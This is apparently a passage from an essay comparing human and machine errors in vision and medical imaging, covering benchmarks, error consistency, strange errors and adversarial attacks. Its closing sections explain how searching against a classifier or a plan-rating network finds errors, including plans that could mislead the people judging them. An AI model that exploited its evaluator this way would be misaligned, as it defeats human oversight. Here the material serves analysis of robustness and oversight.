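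Later work has found some sources of the racial signal in medical images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the way an X-ray is taken affects networks' predictions of race. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* examined heart scans and found that the networks responded most to areas outside the heart, including fat under the skin and flaws in the image. The networks' accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the scans, but fell when they cropped the scans tightly around it. Part of the signal may therefore be an artefact in Buckner's sense, even though it predicts patients' self-reported race.

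A network that can detect more than a doctor isn't necessarily better at diagnosis. *Drop the shortcuts* found that networks can use demographic features as shortcuts to detect disease, which can make them less accurate for some groups than for others. A doctor checking such a network can't see race in the scan, so they have little chance of noticing that the network is using it.

Researchers can sometimes judge a system by both a human standard and an independent one. *A Hematologist-Level Deep Learning Algorithm (BMSNet)* describes a network that estimates the proportions of different cells in bone marrow. Its estimates agreed most closely with those of the three specialists who had trained it, but this doesn't show that those specialists were right. The researchers therefore also compared the estimates with flow cytometry, a laboratory method that measures cells individually. The network's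 average correlation with those measurements was 0.960, compared with 0.952 to 0.990 for the six specialists. By this standard it was about as good as the specialists, though the comparison included only ten samples.

### Performance and competence

Test scores may also be misleading because a system can know more than it shows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, which suggests that they expect it to fall.

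A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This made it more plausible that chimpanzees lack the underlying ability.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

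- **Limit machines like humans.** Elsayed and colleagues did this when they blurred the networks' input as the eye does. The resulting perturbations also influenced people.
- **Limit humans like machines.** Zhou and Firestone did this when they made people choose from a network's labels.
- **Give each a task that suits it.** This may require different images for people and machines.

The third condition changed the interpretation of an experiment with small pieces of photographs. People can recognise an aeroplane from a patch that shows its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch gets slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, and the researchers concluded that people rely on discrete features and networks don't. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When another team chose patches by testing a network, its accuracy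 dropped sharply too. People and networks still needed different patches, so different features were useful to them, but the new result removed much of the support for the claim that they recognise objects by fundamentally different processes.

Firestone's example of a difference that remains under all three conditions is judging whether two shapes are the same. People find this task trivial, but nine networks performed at or near chance. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. These results are evidence only about those networks, which lacked feedback connections. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later questioned whether visual reasoning tasks require such connections.

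Researchers could explain away every failure as a mere limit on performance. The distinction between competence and performance is useful only if they say which limit they mean, remove it or impose it on both humans and machines, and accept the result. The distinction also matters more to a psychologist, who may care mainly about competence, than to a passenger in a self-driving car, who needs the car to stop. If a network would recognise a stop sign only after the image was blurred, that doesn't help the passenger unless the blurring is built into the car's system.

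People also have performance limits, which are easy to forget. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation". A critic who laughs at a machine's mistake may be comparing the machine with an attentive person performing well.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how well people ordinarily do on easy questions. It contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people solved its original question.

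The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. They had no time limit, but also no calculator or other aids. Kelly and colleagues attribute all of the human errors on these questions to the people themselves, not to unclear wording.

The models did less well when they had to be consistent. This score is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Much of the drop is just arithmetic. Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors on different questions were independent, it would get four different questions right

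0.978⁴ ≈ 91.5%

of the time. If all 16 tries were independent, the figure would be only 70%. Astra's actual score is close to the first number because it usually failed the same questions each time and seldom failed the others.

The people took no comparable test, since each answered an original question only once. If their errors were independent, a person who is right 90.8% of the time would get four questions right about 68% of the time. This is a rough guess, because a person's errors may cluster on bad days or on particular kinds of question. The consistency scores show that the best models are less reliable than their scores on single tries suggest, but not that they are less reliable than people.

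The selection of questions also favors people. The final set leaves out questions that most people failed or that only half of them solved, which raises the human score. On all 315 original questions, people were right 80.3% of the time. But every question had to make at least one model from a slightly older group fail, which counts against machines.

The types of error are more informative than the ranking. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. People did best on the visual questions and worst on those that involved calculation or following rules, while the models did the opposite. Across 19 narrower question types, human and machine accuracy correlated at −0.64, so types that were easier for people tended to be harder for machines.

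Machines score much lower on a harsher test. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. The best of eight models solved 65.6%, even though one correct answer in three tries was enough, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. These results show that machines still fail many easy visual questions, but they don't measure how often machines fail on the questions people ordinarily ask, because the researchers had removed questions that models already answered reliably.

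### Whether people and machines fail on the same images

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different images. Researchers measure the overlap with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two classifiers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the images. If they agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

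*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to distorted photographs and sketches that people had seen for 200 milliseconds. An existing network had an error consistency of 0.28 with people. Blurring its input images raised this to 0.37 without any retraining, which halved the remaining gap between the network's agreement with people and people's agreement with one another. The blur that worked best removed roughly the same detail that human vision filters out in a brief look. This illustrates Firestone's first condition, because part of an apparent difference in judgment came from a difference in input.

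Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped distorted images by how much harder they were for people than clear ones, then compared models with people at each level of difficulty. Models trained on both images and text were the closest to people overall, but no model's errors agreed with people's nearly as much as people's errors agreed with each other. The models were typically more accurate than people on clear images, but this greater accuracy did not make their errors humanlike.

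Perfect accuracy would eliminate the overlap. If a machine is always right and people are right 90% of the time, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 90%, so κ is 0. A machine must therefore make some of the same mistakes as people to score high on resemblance to them, which is desirable in a model of human vision but not in a medical scanner.

Kang and colleagues found that accurate models share some failures with people who look carefully. The errors of models that read the image and question together overlapped most with those of people who had unlimited time. Each of the 20 models also correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people got wrong under the best viewing conditions. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that newer models make fewer visual errors of every type than older ones,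 but sometimes still rely on different parts of an image when they describe a scene.

### Whether bizarre errors are worse than ordinary ones

People may forgive a classifier for confusing two similar snakes but not for calling a panda a gibbon. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) argues that this reaction is partly justified. It calls an error "strange" if it results from a change that people can't notice or would consider irrelevant, and if it would strike people as radically wrong once they knew the truth. Some ordinary photographs also cause strange errors, without any attacker.

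Their argument builds on an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In it, a man named Roger looks at pictures and says which ones show cubes. He is nearly always right, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such a blunder should make us doubt that Roger's beliefs about cubes were well justified, even though he is so often right.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs then imagine an oncologist who judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy and a machine that classifies the same patient as ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the machine in 990. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified to the extent that the process behind it reliably produces true beliefs, so they would give more weight to the machine's output. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that an error count leaves out what kinds of errors were made. We can usually ignore the kinds of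 errors a human expert makes because we make similar mistakes ourselves and know roughly what to expect. We don't have this background knowledge about the machine's errors.

The reliabilist position is easier to judge with numbers. If the oncologist and the machine make errors independently, there are two ways for them to disagree:

- the machine is right and the oncologist wrong: 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% of cases
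- the oncologist is right and the machine wrong: 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95% of cases

The machine is therefore right in about 84% of their disagreements. That is well below 99%, but still a good reason to prefer the machine's answer if nothing else distinguishes the cases.

The example also fits the argument about strangeness poorly, because it allows only two answers. Rathkopf and Heinrichs acknowledge that it is unclear whether a mistake can be radical when the choice is between yes and no. Their other example is better because the system chooses among hundreds of neurological conditions and diagnoses a brain tumour as meningitis.

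A reliabilist can explain much of our reaction to Roger. Calling a cube a hippopotamus suggests that Roger doesn't judge cubes by their shape, so he may make more errors on new pictures than his record suggests. But if we knew that Roger would be right about 99% of every kind of picture we will ever show him, it is hard to see why the hippopotamus error should make us trust his next answer less than that of an equally accurate person who makes ordinary mistakes. Rathkopf and Heinrichs could fairly reply that we never know this about a machine. But then the machine's answers are less justified because we are unsure how reliable it is, not because its errors are bizarre.

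Strange errors can also be less harmful than natural ones. A person who mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible lookalike may die, whereas a machine that labels it "teapot" won't lead anyone to eat it. Strange errors are also often easier to catch. If a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 cases and eight are odd enough for a nurse to notice, only two get through. But people can't catch errors this way when they can't judge the image themselves, as when a machine identifies race from an X-ray.

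Humphreys suggests accepting only machines whose errors are never stranger than a set limit. The relevant scientists would set that limit by judging how similar the possible answers are. No finite set of tests can prove that a machine will never exceed it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs add that the rule would probably exclude some accurate machines in favour of less accurate ones. With the numbers in their example, replacing the machine with the oncologist would add 40 errors per 1,000 patients to avoid at most ten strange ones. They conclude that we have to live with strange errors for now, and that compensation for patients shouldn't always depend on finding someone to blame.

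### Relying on a machine when someone searches for its errors

A track record is a good guide only if new cases arise in much the same way as the old ones. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing cases based on how the machine responds to them. Suppose someone alters a share of the patients' scans so that the machine always gets them wrong, while the oncologist is as accurate as before. Once the share exceeds about 4%, the machine makes more errors than the oncologist. At 5%, the oncologist is right in about 55% of their disagreements, even though the machine is still right 99% of the time on unaltered scans.

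The same problem can arise without an attacker. Suppose that somebody generates five million pictures and keeps the one that a classifier scores highest for "cat". The classifier is excellent, but it gives one picture in a million a score far above that of any real cat. The chance that the collection contains at least one such picture is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000 ≈ 99.3%.

The winning picture is therefore almost certainly an error, although the classifier would be right about nearly any picture chosen at random. Following the gradient can find such errors with far fewer tries. Likewise, a network might correctly rate almost every plan that people normally propose, but if a powerful system searches an enormous number of plans for the one the network rates highest, that plan might still be terrible.

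Hardening is more difficult for plans than for photographs. Engineers have to decide in advance which changes an attacker can make, and they need correct labels for the altered cases. When only a few pixels change slightly, the original photograph's label is usually good enough. A small change to a plan can have large consequences, so engineers can't rely on the original label in the same way. Asking people to judge every altered plan would be slow, and a search might also find plans that mislead them.

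A more optimistic view is that larger models make errors more like ours, so the remaining adversarial examples will look less bizarre. Some evidence supports this. When the shape of one object conflicts with the texture of another, people go by shape about 96% of the time. Many older networks mostly went by texture, but a 22-billion-parameter network published in 2023 went by shape 87% of the time. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from size alone, since researchers were also trying to make networks rely more on shape. Wolff and colleagues increased a network's reliance on shape just by blurring its input. Reliance on shape is also weak evidence about errors that only a search would find.

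Even a machine that made exactly the same errors as people would be vulnerable to an attacker who searched for images that fool it. Gaziv and colleagues used perturbations designed on hardened networks to change about 90% of people's answers after a brief look. A person who makes such a mistake can look again, ask someone else or become suspicious after seeing several odd pictures. A machine that copied only the person's first impressions would have none of these protections, and a search program could try millions of images on it, far more than a person could view before tiring.
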